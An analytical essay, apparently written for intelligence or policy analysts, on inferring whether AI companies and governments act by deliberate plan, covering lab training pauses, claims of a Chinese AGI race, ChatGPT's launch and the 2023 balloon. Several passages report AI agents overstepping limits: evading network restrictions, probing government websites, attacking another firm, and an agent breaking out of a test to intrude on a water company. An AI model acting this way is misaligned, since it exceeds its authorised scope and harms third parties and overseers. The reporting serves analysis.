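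OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were harder to check. After the Hugging Face attack, it imposed a two-week pause on training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed this pause to an agent that evaded network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents probed government websites.

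Outsiders knew about the July attack because Hugging Face had disclosed it and METR had investigated. They could not tell whether the training had stopped, because the same chips could have switched to serving customers.

The August pause does poorly on the costly-signal condition. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, so it visibly gave up little. It had much to gain from being believed, because its agents had just broken into another firm, and could well have made that sacrifice even if it was insincere. It might also have paused only to avoid another expensive incident, whatever it thought about the wider dangers of AI.

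Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can confirm that the model was not released, but they can't inspect the tests, and OpenAI would also have delayed a model that was merely unfinished.

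Giving up a flagship release probably cost OpenAI more than two weeks of training. But the cost may have been about the same whether or not the company was sincere about safety, because either way it would lose the same sales and want to avoid the lawsuits that a badly behaved model could bring. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI thought the model was a liability than that it would put safety ahead of profit.

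### Promises that companies can take back

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and removed that promise. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

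The original pledge looked like a case of tying hands, which works only if breaking a promise hurts the company more than keeping it. Anthropic still sold its shares in a record-breaking debut nine months later. It may have lost trust or staff in ways outsiders can't measure, but the penalty was evidently bearable. An analyst who had treated the pledge as nearly binding should have given it, and similar pledges by other companies, less weight from then on.

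The reversal doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere when it made the pledge, because competition can make a sincere promise too hard to keep. Anthropic also changed the rule in public, which gave observers more information than quietly ignoring it would have. The new rule helped to predict the company's behaviour. A developer that will pause only when it is well ahead is likely to call for pacing that preserves its lead, as Amodei did seven months later.

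Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. He has asked for legislation that would take some of those decisions away from companies. Until such a law exists, the analyst should put more trust in a postponement that a company has written into a prospectus or contract, where others can hold it liable for changing its plans, than in one its chief executive has announced in an essay.

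## Deciding whose plan it is: company, ministry or country

So far the analyst has been judging a company, but her minister is more likely to ask about the company's country. By the time he uses her findings in a speech, "the company doubled its power supply" may have become "they are preparing to overtake us". The new version is a claim about a government, and nothing she has seen at the site supports it yet.

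She needs evidence that connects the company's expansion to the government. The government may have ordered the expansion, paid for it, permitted it or never heard of it. The expansion alone barely helps her tell which, because a growing company would probably want the extra power anyway. An American company's expansion would be equally weak evidence about the US government's plans.

### Three explanations for one action

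Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban Missile Crisis in three ways. The first treats a government as a single person who chooses the best means to an end. The second treats it as a set of large organisations that mostly follow their own routines. In the third, officials who want different things bargain, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen alone.

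The Soviet missile sites in Cuba show why it matters whether a move reflects a government's plan or an organisation's routine. Moscow shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews camouflaged the sites poorly and laid them out much as they did at home, which helped American photo analysts recognise them. Anyone who attributes both acts to a single plan has to explain why it called for hiding the missiles in transit but not once they reached Cuba. Allison's organisational explanation is that the construction crews built the sites the way they always had.

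An analyst can use the three explanations as a checklist.

| Explanation | Question to ask | How it might explain the doubled data centre | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unitary choice** | What would the country gain if its leaders chose this? | Leaders want a national lead in AI and ordered a larger site | An order, dedicated funding, matching moves by other companies |
| **Organisational routine** | Whose targets or procedures would have led to this anyway? | Local officials had a quota of computing capacity to fill | Similar sites elsewhere, some with few customers |
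| **Internal bargaining** | Who wanted something else, and what did they get? | The company accepted domestic chips in return for more electricity | Leaks, reversals, open disputes between ministries |

Routine explains a good deal of Chinese data-centre construction. Observers usually think first of a single national decision, because people tend to see more central direction in a rival than there is. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short essays by specialists, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether there was enough demand or electricity. The national plan of March 2026 tries to rein them in. A foreign analyst who measured Beijing's ambition by counting those data centres would have included some that Beijing considered a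 waste of money.

A government may also direct one part of a company's work and leave the rest alone. According to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), Chinese leaders have pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware but have not put the same pressure on their training methods. A developer's purchase of Huawei chips is therefore better evidence of the state's intentions than the developer's choice of training method.

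Internal bargaining is the hardest explanation to test from outside, especially in a political system where officials argue in private. It can also explain almost any outcome after the fact. The analyst should use it only when she can name the parties and say what each wanted.

### The Commission's claim

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The recommendation, the commission's best-known, appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project national priority for supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

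The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence behind that sentence in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In the 793-page report, he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely said the report had given no evidence that China was racing, but he did not claim that it wasn't.

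The chapter does contain evidence of a broader ambition. It describes how China adopted a national AI strategy two months after Google's AlphaGo beat the country's best Go player in 2017, and cites an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. It also quotes researchers who found that most of the government's investment funds fall short of their goals. All of this is evidence about whether Beijing wants to lead in AI, and few people dispute that it does.

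Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, defended the recommendation by telling Axios (2025) that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and arguing that the United States had to get there first. That could be a reason to fund the project even if Beijing had no AGI plan, so it doesn't support Helberg's claim.

"China is racing towards AGI" can mean at least three things: that Chinese companies are competing to build AGI, that the government wants China to lead the world in AI, or that the government is running a programme to build AGI before the United States does. Only the last would closely match the project that the Commission proposed, and it needs the most evidence.

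### What the evidence from China shows

The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 and set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry. Lovely put the target at about $190 billion in 2024 money, less than the $224 billion that one forecast gave for the American market in 2030, and concluded that it looked like ordinary industrial growth. The target is weak evidence about present aims either way, because officials chose it years before ChatGPT.

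The evidence of a race to AGI is stronger for Chinese companies than for their government. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the chief executives of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and Alibaba, have said they want to build it. Their budgets are much smaller than their American competitors'. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This doesn't show a lack of interest, because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. They would probably spend less than their rivals whatever they or their government wanted.

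The "AI Plus" policy, which Premier Li Qiang announced in 2024, is better evidence about the state because the state wrote it. It is meant to spread AI through industry and public services, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Kulacki (2025) reports a similar account in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. An unnamed Chinese university expert said at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025 that the large companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy.

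Steve Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, yet after meeting officials, investors and researchers in China in 2024, he reported no interest there in an AI arms race. His account is stronger evidence than the same words from someone who had always doubted the race, or from an expert at a Chinese university, who might be expected to play it down. However, it reached Lovely's readers second-hand and predates DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

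In March 2025, American intelligence agencies said the Chinese state had a national strategy to make China the most influential AI power by 2030. A year later they wrote that China was "driving AI adoption at scale", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that China aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

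The official who presented the assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) did not mention AGI, but this means little because the assessment mainly covers threats in the coming year. The agencies may have secret evidence for the 2030 goal they attribute to China, but China had published a very similar goal in 2017. An analyst should not count the agencies' statement and the published plan as two separate pieces of evidence unless she knows that the agencies had another source.

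The most direct evidence on AGI is half a sentence in China's five-year plan for 2026–30, which the legislature approved in March 2026. The government pledged to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing has not settled on a route. An online forum post was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, although its writer noticed how little space the phrase took up in the 140-page document. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than AGI.

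Readers disagreed about the rest of the plan too. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and noted military metaphors and talk of fierce international competition. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted its promise of "extraordinary measures". Separating ambition in AI from ambition for AGI makes these readings easier to reconcile. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* says the plan emphasizes using AI across the economy. Janes reports that the plan also gives priority to preparing the armed forces for "intelligentised" warfare, but an army can seek AI for drones and targeting without seeking AGI.

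| Evidence | What it shows about the state | What it shows about companies |
|---|---|---|
| **National plan, 2017** | It wanted China to lead in AI by 2030 | Little |
| **Founders' statements** | At most, that it tolerates their ambition | Several want to build AGI |
| **AI Plus, from 2024** | It puts adoption first | Which kinds of work officials will reward |
| **Low spending and few chips** | Little, since it may lack the means or the desire | They can't match American budgets |
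| **Pressure to buy Chinese chips** | It wants independence from American suppliers | Their purchases may not reflect their own preferences |
| **US intelligence, 2025–26** | American agencies believe it wants to displace the United States | Little |
| **Five-year plan, 2026** | It is interested in AGI but has made no firm commitment | Leading ones get more freedom to choose their methods in state projects |

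A state-led attempt to build AGI would probably also need to pool many of the country's best chips. Transformer found no concerted move to do so. The five-year plan does continue work on a national computing network and raises the possibility of very large clusters, but Schaefer explains the network as a way to send work to half-idle data centres. If officials took chips from several companies and gave them to one developer for months, that would be much stronger evidence of a national project.

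Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a state has a programme to build AGI first. She gives founders a 0.9 probability of talking about AGI if the programme exists and 0.7 if it doesn't. Her corresponding probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5 for a five-year plan with only one hedged reference to AGI, and 0.4 and 0.9 for seeing no concentration of chips. Combining all three might lower her probability of a state programme to about 26%.

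These figures assume that a government with such a programme would often reveal it. If it hid the programme well, the 0.3 might become 0.5 and the 0.4 might become 0.9, and her final estimate would be 56%. Public documents are therefore evidence mainly against an open race. But a secret race would be hard to run, because the chips would have to come from companies that are already short of them, and those companies' customers and competitors would probably notice.

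On the public evidence, Beijing almost certainly wants to lead in AI, and some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. If Helberg meant a government programme, his claim is unproven and probably wrong.

### How American intentions look from Beijing

Chinese observers face the same problem with the United States, and American export controls are some of their best evidence. Washington introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The following March, China's State Council argued that "containment" from outside required faster progress toward technological self-reliance, according to USCC. Because the controls were an act of government, the Council didn't have to infer a company's link to the state, but it still had to infer the purpose of the controls.

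The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how the controls could look like one long plan. Officials added technologies and Chinese companies to their lists and changed the performance limits for chips. When Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the rules, they banned that too, in April 2025. Each step might look to Beijing like part of a campaign to hold China down. But regulators usually try to close any gap they find in a rule, so some of these steps could have been routine.

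Company essays can make the pattern look more deliberate. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and later offer those rivals a share of the benefits on the democracies' terms. An analyst in Beijing who read the essay alongside the export controls might conclude that Washington wanted a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could resist it.

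That inference would have been partly right in 2024. According to Transformer, important members of the Biden administration had come to fear that China might reach AGI first, and they used chip controls to prevent it. A year later, the same inference would have been much less reliable. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Nvidia wanted to sell those chips, while Anthropic wanted to stop the sales. American policy in this period is easier to explain as the result of bargaining, in which different sides won at different times, than as a single plan. Amodei's essay gave only one side's position.

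The Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan is poor evidence of a state project to build AGI, because it was mainly about getting the world to adopt American technology. Its language still sounds like a national plan to race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* notes that the plan was called "Winning the AI Race", and its opening line described a race for "global dominance". A Chinese analyst could therefore quote stronger official words about an American race than an American could quote about a Chinese one.

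The Commission's "Manhattan Project" was not a decision by the United States either, since the Commission can only advise Congress. China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, cited experts who thought the Commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive. Chinese state media later treated the calls by three American executives for a slowdown in September 2026 as one coordinated national move.

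Such readings can affect policy on the other side. Transformer reports that after the action plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI and relied on chips from Taiwan, it might consider action against Taiwan that it would otherwise have ruled out. This is an outside author's forecast, and the same author thought that officials in Beijing had probably not worked through what a decisive advantage would mean.

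### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They feared that Moscow could use this lead, the "missile gap", for blackmail or even a successful first strike. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser. It reports that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

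By then the fear had already benefited some people. Lovely notes that the supposed gap helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, received many more of them. The Army and Navy had questioned the gap, but officials sidelined their objections and kept the true Soviet numbers secret for years.

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had their own reasons to doubt the missile gap, and they were right. An observer who knew each service's interests could have judged which estimate it was likely to favour, but not how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

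Lovely sees something similar beginning in AI. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned that the United States faced a "compute gap". The parallel works better for claims about chips than for claims about AGI. The missile gap was a mistake about capability, which better intelligence on the Soviet sites could correct, but counting buildings won't show whether Chinese leaders intend to build AGI.

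The wartime atomic bomb is a closer comparison, because the American scientists who pushed for it were guessing at a rival's plan. They feared that Germany was building one too. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, because his advisers thought it would take three or four years and he needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judges that the Americans were still right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. The writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, criticises the project's leaders for not asking what the bomb was for once it became obvious that there was no serious rival.

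### Who gains from the race story

AI companies have used fear of China to ask for many different things. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI invoked it while calling for more military spending on AI. In the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one for $249 million. Opponents of a Californian safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the US action plan and tied China to every policy it wanted.

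In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Helberg also has a commercial tie, as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

A company that wants contracts will warn about China whether or not China is racing, so its warning has a likelihood ratio near one. But the company's interest in giving the warning does not prove that there is no race. Some of those who give the warning also seem to believe it, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling them.

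The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research centres that shaped Biden's export controls. The article criticises policies those centres helped create, so the funding doesn't seem to have determined its position here.

The analyst should base her judgment on the evidence a speaker can produce. Altman, for example, could have named the Chinese project's budget, director or buildings. She should also record when each piece of evidence appeared, because believing that a rival is racing can start a race. If Congress funded a Manhattan Project for AGI and Beijing answered with its own, Helberg's sentence would become accurate, and only the dates would show that the Chinese programme was a response.

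## Testing whether there was a plan at all

An analyst who asks whether a company or a government planned a move assumes that someone planned it, which may be wrong. A release date can slip, a junior official can exceed his instructions, and an AI agent can do something nobody asked for. Observers tend to overlook such explanations for a rival's moves, so the analyst needs a way to test for them.

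### The bias towards central direction

Jervis proposed in 1968 that governments see more central control, discipline and coordination in each other's behaviour than actually exists. Outsiders see the finished policy but not the bargaining, misunderstandings and disobedience behind it. They then construct a rational explanation, even though they know that no such explanation would fit their own government's policies. Jervis noted a similar habit in the US House of Representatives, where members of each party thought the other was more united.

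In the late 1880s the American and German governments tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Both therefore became more suspicious, although neither had ordered the provocations.

The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), a chapter of Heuer's book, applies the same idea to intelligence analysts. They know that accidents, blunders and badly executed orders cause many events, but these make a less coherent story than a plan does. The evidence for them also arrives late, often only when officials publish memoirs or archives open. During the Second World War, Londoners developed theories about where German bombs would fall and used them to decide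 where to live. A later study found that the clusters of hits were close to random.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Heuer wrote that people attribute others' behaviour too much to character and too little to circumstances, and that many experiments had shown this. In the best-known experiment, which Edward Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated each writer's real opinion. Even when participants knew the writers had not chosen their side, they thought the writers of pro-Castro essays liked Castro more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. Other researchers have repeatedly found the same effect.

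The evidence is much weaker for Heuer's related claim that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in 2006 and found an average difference close to zero. The difference did appear for negative events, which are the kind governments usually argue about, and it reversed for positive ones.

Neither finding is quite about planning. Evelyn Rosset came closer in 2008, when she found that hurried participants more often judged accidental-sounding acts, such as breaking a window, to be deliberate. But Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow reported in 2012 that people were no more likely to infer an intention than to infer its absence. The participants in all these studies judged individuals, not ministries or companies. Jervis's hypothesis therefore rests mainly on historical cases, which he chose as illustrations. He did not count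 how often observers mistook a real plan for a muddle.

Knowing about the bias may not help the analyst much. The Center for the Study of Intelligence compares such biases to optical illusions, which still look convincing to people who know how they work. The analyst therefore has one more reason to keep "no settled plan" on her list and give it a probability.

### A release two days before a summit

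Suppose a company in the rival country releases a powerful model two days before the two governments meet for a summit on AI. At first, an analyst considers only that the company meant the release as a message to the summit or that it had scheduled the date long before. She then adds a third explanation, that the company improvised the release.

| | Deliberate message | Scheduled long before | Improvised release |
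|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior with two explanations** | 0.30 | 0.70 | Not considered |
| **Prior with three explanations** | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| **How probable is a release on that date?** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| **Result with two explanations** | 0.81 | 0.19 | Not considered |
| **Result with three explanations** | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With two explanations, Bayes' rule gives 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for a message and 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the schedule, so the probability of a message is 81%. If a third explanation has a prior probability of 40% and the other two priors shrink in proportion, the products are 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 for a message, 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.021 for the schedule and 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the third explanation. The probability of a message then falls to 39%.

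The figure for an improvised release is as high as 0.3 because competitors might also be hurrying to launch before the summit takes over the news, and a company afraid of launching after them could easily end up with the same date.

In both calculations, a message is about 4.3 times as probable as a long-standing schedule. The analyst's first comparison was correct, but she treated those two explanations as the only possible ones.

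The new result depends heavily on the prior for improvisation. If she had given it 10% instead of 40%, a message would still be 69% probable. She can partly check this prior by counting how many of its earlier releases the company announced in advance and how many surprised its own partners. An analyst who assigned 40% to improvisation every time, without checking, would eventually dismiss a real campaign as improvisation.

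### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

The calculation assumes that a planned release and an improvised one would leave different evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an observer can't use an agent's behaviour to separate what it wants from how well it plans.

They describe an agent by two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's skill, haste and error. If π is the agent's complete behaviour, then

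p(R) = π

An observer sees an agent's behaviour and has to infer both its reward function and its planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the agent wants. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal. More observation would not help, since they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

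The release before the summit, for instance, fits three quite different companies.

| What the company wants | How well it plans | Why it released the model when it did |
|---|---|---|
| **To put pressure on the negotiators** | Well | It chose the date for its effect |
| **To stay out of politics** | Badly | Nobody checked the diplomatic calendar |
| **To help the talks succeed** | Very badly | It expected an impressive model to put the delegates in a good mood |

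Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, does not rule out some absurd explanations of an agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and by that measure these are about as simple as any that fit. One is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that its only goal is to do exactly what it does. A third is that it wants to avoid doing exactly that but always picks the option it likes least.

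An observer can also reverse both the goal and the planning in a sensible explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite and chooses actions that work against what it wants. The new explanation fits the same behaviour and is hardly longer than the original. For example, a company that seems to want to pressure the negotiators could instead want to please them but consistently choose the wrong way to do it.

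Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation might be long and still be part of the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics may take pages to write down and still be the shortest account of what happens. Even then, an analyst could hardly use simplicity to distinguish the sensible explanation from its reversed version.

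People still judge each other's aims every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An analyst can reasonably assume that companies want revenue, that officials dislike humiliation and that hardly anyone works steadily against their own aims. These assumptions are enough to dismiss absurd explanations, and they make the third company in the table improbable. They help much less in telling the first company from the second, because companies do send messages and also forget to check calendars.

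With these assumptions, however, the analyst can look for a situation in which the first two companies would behave differently. If her government complains, the careless company will probably apologise and avoid the date of the next summit, while the company that was sending a message has more reason to send another.

Such assumptions may also be wrong about foreigners. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An analyst who learned how sensible companies behave by watching domestic ones may misjudge a foreign company whose managers answer to different people.

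### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and other companies soon hurried to release their own chatbots. These events alone do not show that OpenAI meant to start a race.

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. They changed their minds in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI.

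OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT quickly but not carelessly. Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, said that executives had spent a whole meeting on whether to release it only weeks before the launch, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. In techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), team members Liam Fedus and Christina Kim recall a debate about timing, in which some colleagues wanted to wait for the more capable GPT-4, or at least for a more polished product. They say that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, cast the deciding vote for an early release. Altman was also in favour, and both men thought it important to get AI to people quickly.

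Competitors' role is less certain. The New York Times reported that some staff feared other companies would launch chatbots first, and The Atlantic later named Anthropic as the company they had in mind. Forbes, the first of the three to publish after the launch, gave other reasons for the change of mind. All three accounts could be true, since people can support the same decision for different reasons. If fear of Anthropic did matter, OpenAI misread its rival, which was holding back its first Claude model at the time.

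OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. The low guesses were reasonable, because OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and almost nobody had been interested.

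Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026). This is weak evidence of haste, with a likelihood ratio close to one, because Toner also said that she was used to the board not being informed. If executives often didn't inform directors, they might have done the same whether they had planned the launch for a year or a fortnight. The bets are better evidence, because staff guessing among themselves had no reason to fake low expectations for outsiders.

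The release was therefore deliberate, in the sense that executives debated and chose it. But they chose it at short notice, and nothing in these accounts suggests they planned its effect on the industry.

Google's managers had little of this evidence when they had to respond. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that they had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented an AI version of its search engine Bing, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Product Shock*. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, which suggests Google was in a hurry too.

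Google had good reason to respond whatever OpenAI had intended, because a popular chatbot threatened its search business. It needed a view of OpenAI's intentions only to predict OpenAI's next moves. A company carrying out a plan to replace web search would probably have had its next products ready. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that its staff were surprised and struggling to catch up, but the interview appeared in March 2023, a month after Google's announcement. The report of the bets followed in November 2023, the story of the deciding vote in December 2024 and Toner's testimony in May 2026. Because of this kind of delay, which Heuer warned about, a company deciding how to respond will usually have seen the signs of a plan before it sees the signs of a muddle.

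### The 2023 balloon

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It later crossed Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles, days before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to visit Beijing. Blinken postponed the trip on 3 February, and an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina the next day.

China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said that winds had pushed a civilian weather airship, which had little ability to steer, far off its planned course. American officials said the craft was a surveillance balloon, and many politicians in Washington treated the flight as a deliberate provocation.

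Observers had to work out whether the balloon was built for spying, whether China meant it to cross the United States, and whether China meant to disrupt Blinken's visit. American officials were confident that it was built for spying, but that did not settle the other two questions. A spy balloon can drift off course as easily as a weather balloon, and China could have lied about the balloon's purpose but told the truth when it said the wind had blown it off course.

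Later evidence pointed towards an accident. In mid-February The Washington Post reported that American officials had tracked the balloon from its launch on Hainan, in China. It had seemed to be heading for Guam before it turned north, and analysts were considering whether the weather had carried it over the American mainland. In September General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told CBS News that the balloon's motor could not have worked against the winds at that height, and that the balloon had collected no intelligence over the United States. The administration had an interest in the second claim, because critics had blamed it for letting the balloon cross the country, but it had less to gain from saying that the wind had carried the balloon there.

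A second Chinese balloon was over Latin America at the same time, and Beijing said that it had also strayed off course. Two balloons straying at once would be a suspicious coincidence only if they could steer well.

Little evidence suggests that China meant the balloon as a message to Blinken. China had agreed to receive him, and its expression of regret fits badly with a plan to drive him away. The evidence best fits the view that the spying programme was deliberate, but that the balloon's route was probably accidental and its timing was bad luck.

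The episode also made Americans quicker to see Chinese plans elsewhere. Between 10 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three more objects over North America. President Biden said a few days later that they were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers.

### Signs of improvisation, and how to fake them

The analyst can look for four signs that nobody had a settled plan. A careful planner could imitate all of them.

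| Sign | What it might look like | How a planner could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing preparation** | A product launches with no price, instructions or support staff | Call the launch an experiment and keep the finished material back |
| **Uncoordinated agencies** | A ministry learns of its own government's move from the news | Keep the ministry in the dark, or mislead it |
| **Quick reversals** | A government withdraws an order within weeks | Make a trial move, watch the reaction, then disown it |
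| **Conflicting explanations** | Officials give different reasons on the same day | Spread several stories so that nobody can disprove them all |

According to Jervis, Germany and Japan sometimes used the second trick, misinforming their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies. An ambassador who believes what he is saying is convincing. Secrecy can produce the same signs without any attempt at deception. If only a few people know about a plan, other departments will be unprepared and will contradict each other when the news breaks.

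A reversal is weaker evidence of improvisation if the actor keeps something it gained. The US government soon lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models but got a promise about later ones, and that promise might have been its goal from the start.

Conflicting explanations are most useful when they appear within hours of the event. People who took part in the same decision often remember it differently two years later, so the disagreements about ChatGPT's launch are weak evidence about whether OpenAI had a plan.

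Suppose the company that released its model before the summit had no instructions or support staff ready. The analyst gives this lack of preparation a probability of 0.6 if the release was improvised, 0.2 if it was a message and 0.1 if the company had scheduled it long before. With this evidence, the probability that the release was improvised rises from 52% to 78%, and the probability that it was a message falls from 39% to 20%.

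Now suppose the company knows how foreign analysts think and would sometimes leave such things out on purpose. If that raises the 0.2 to 0.5, the probability of a message is 38%, almost exactly what it was before she checked.

Faking an accident can defeat the planner's purpose, though, depending on what the planner wants. A company that wants to put pressure on the summit needs some delegates to think it chose the release date, so it can't make the release look entirely accidental. But a company that wants to hide a long-term programme gains if everyone believes the release was an accident. The four signs are therefore better evidence against a deliberate message than against a concealed plan.

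## Judging acts by AI agents and assessments written with AI

A water company in the analyst's own country finds an intruder in its network and traces the connection to the doubled data centre. The site's owner apologises and says that an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task with little further direction, broke out of a test without being told to. A company that had ordered the attack would probably say the same. But in 2026 outside investigators found that something very similar had happened at OpenAI, so the analyst can't dismiss the explanation.

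### Five questions about one intrusion

Her minister asks whether the rival country attacked the water company. To answer him, she needs to split his question into five.

| Question | Evidence that helps | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Which system acted?** | Network records, traces left by the software | Who made the system, and who else has a copy |
| **Who built it?** | The code, the developer's own account | Whether the builder had any control over its use |
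| **Who was running it?** | Accounts, rented servers, payments | Whether the operator wanted this act |
| **Was the act authorised?** | Instructions, limits placed on the system, how staff reacted | Why anyone would have ordered it |
| **What was it for?** | The choice of targets, what the intruder took or damaged | Whether it belonged to a wider plan |

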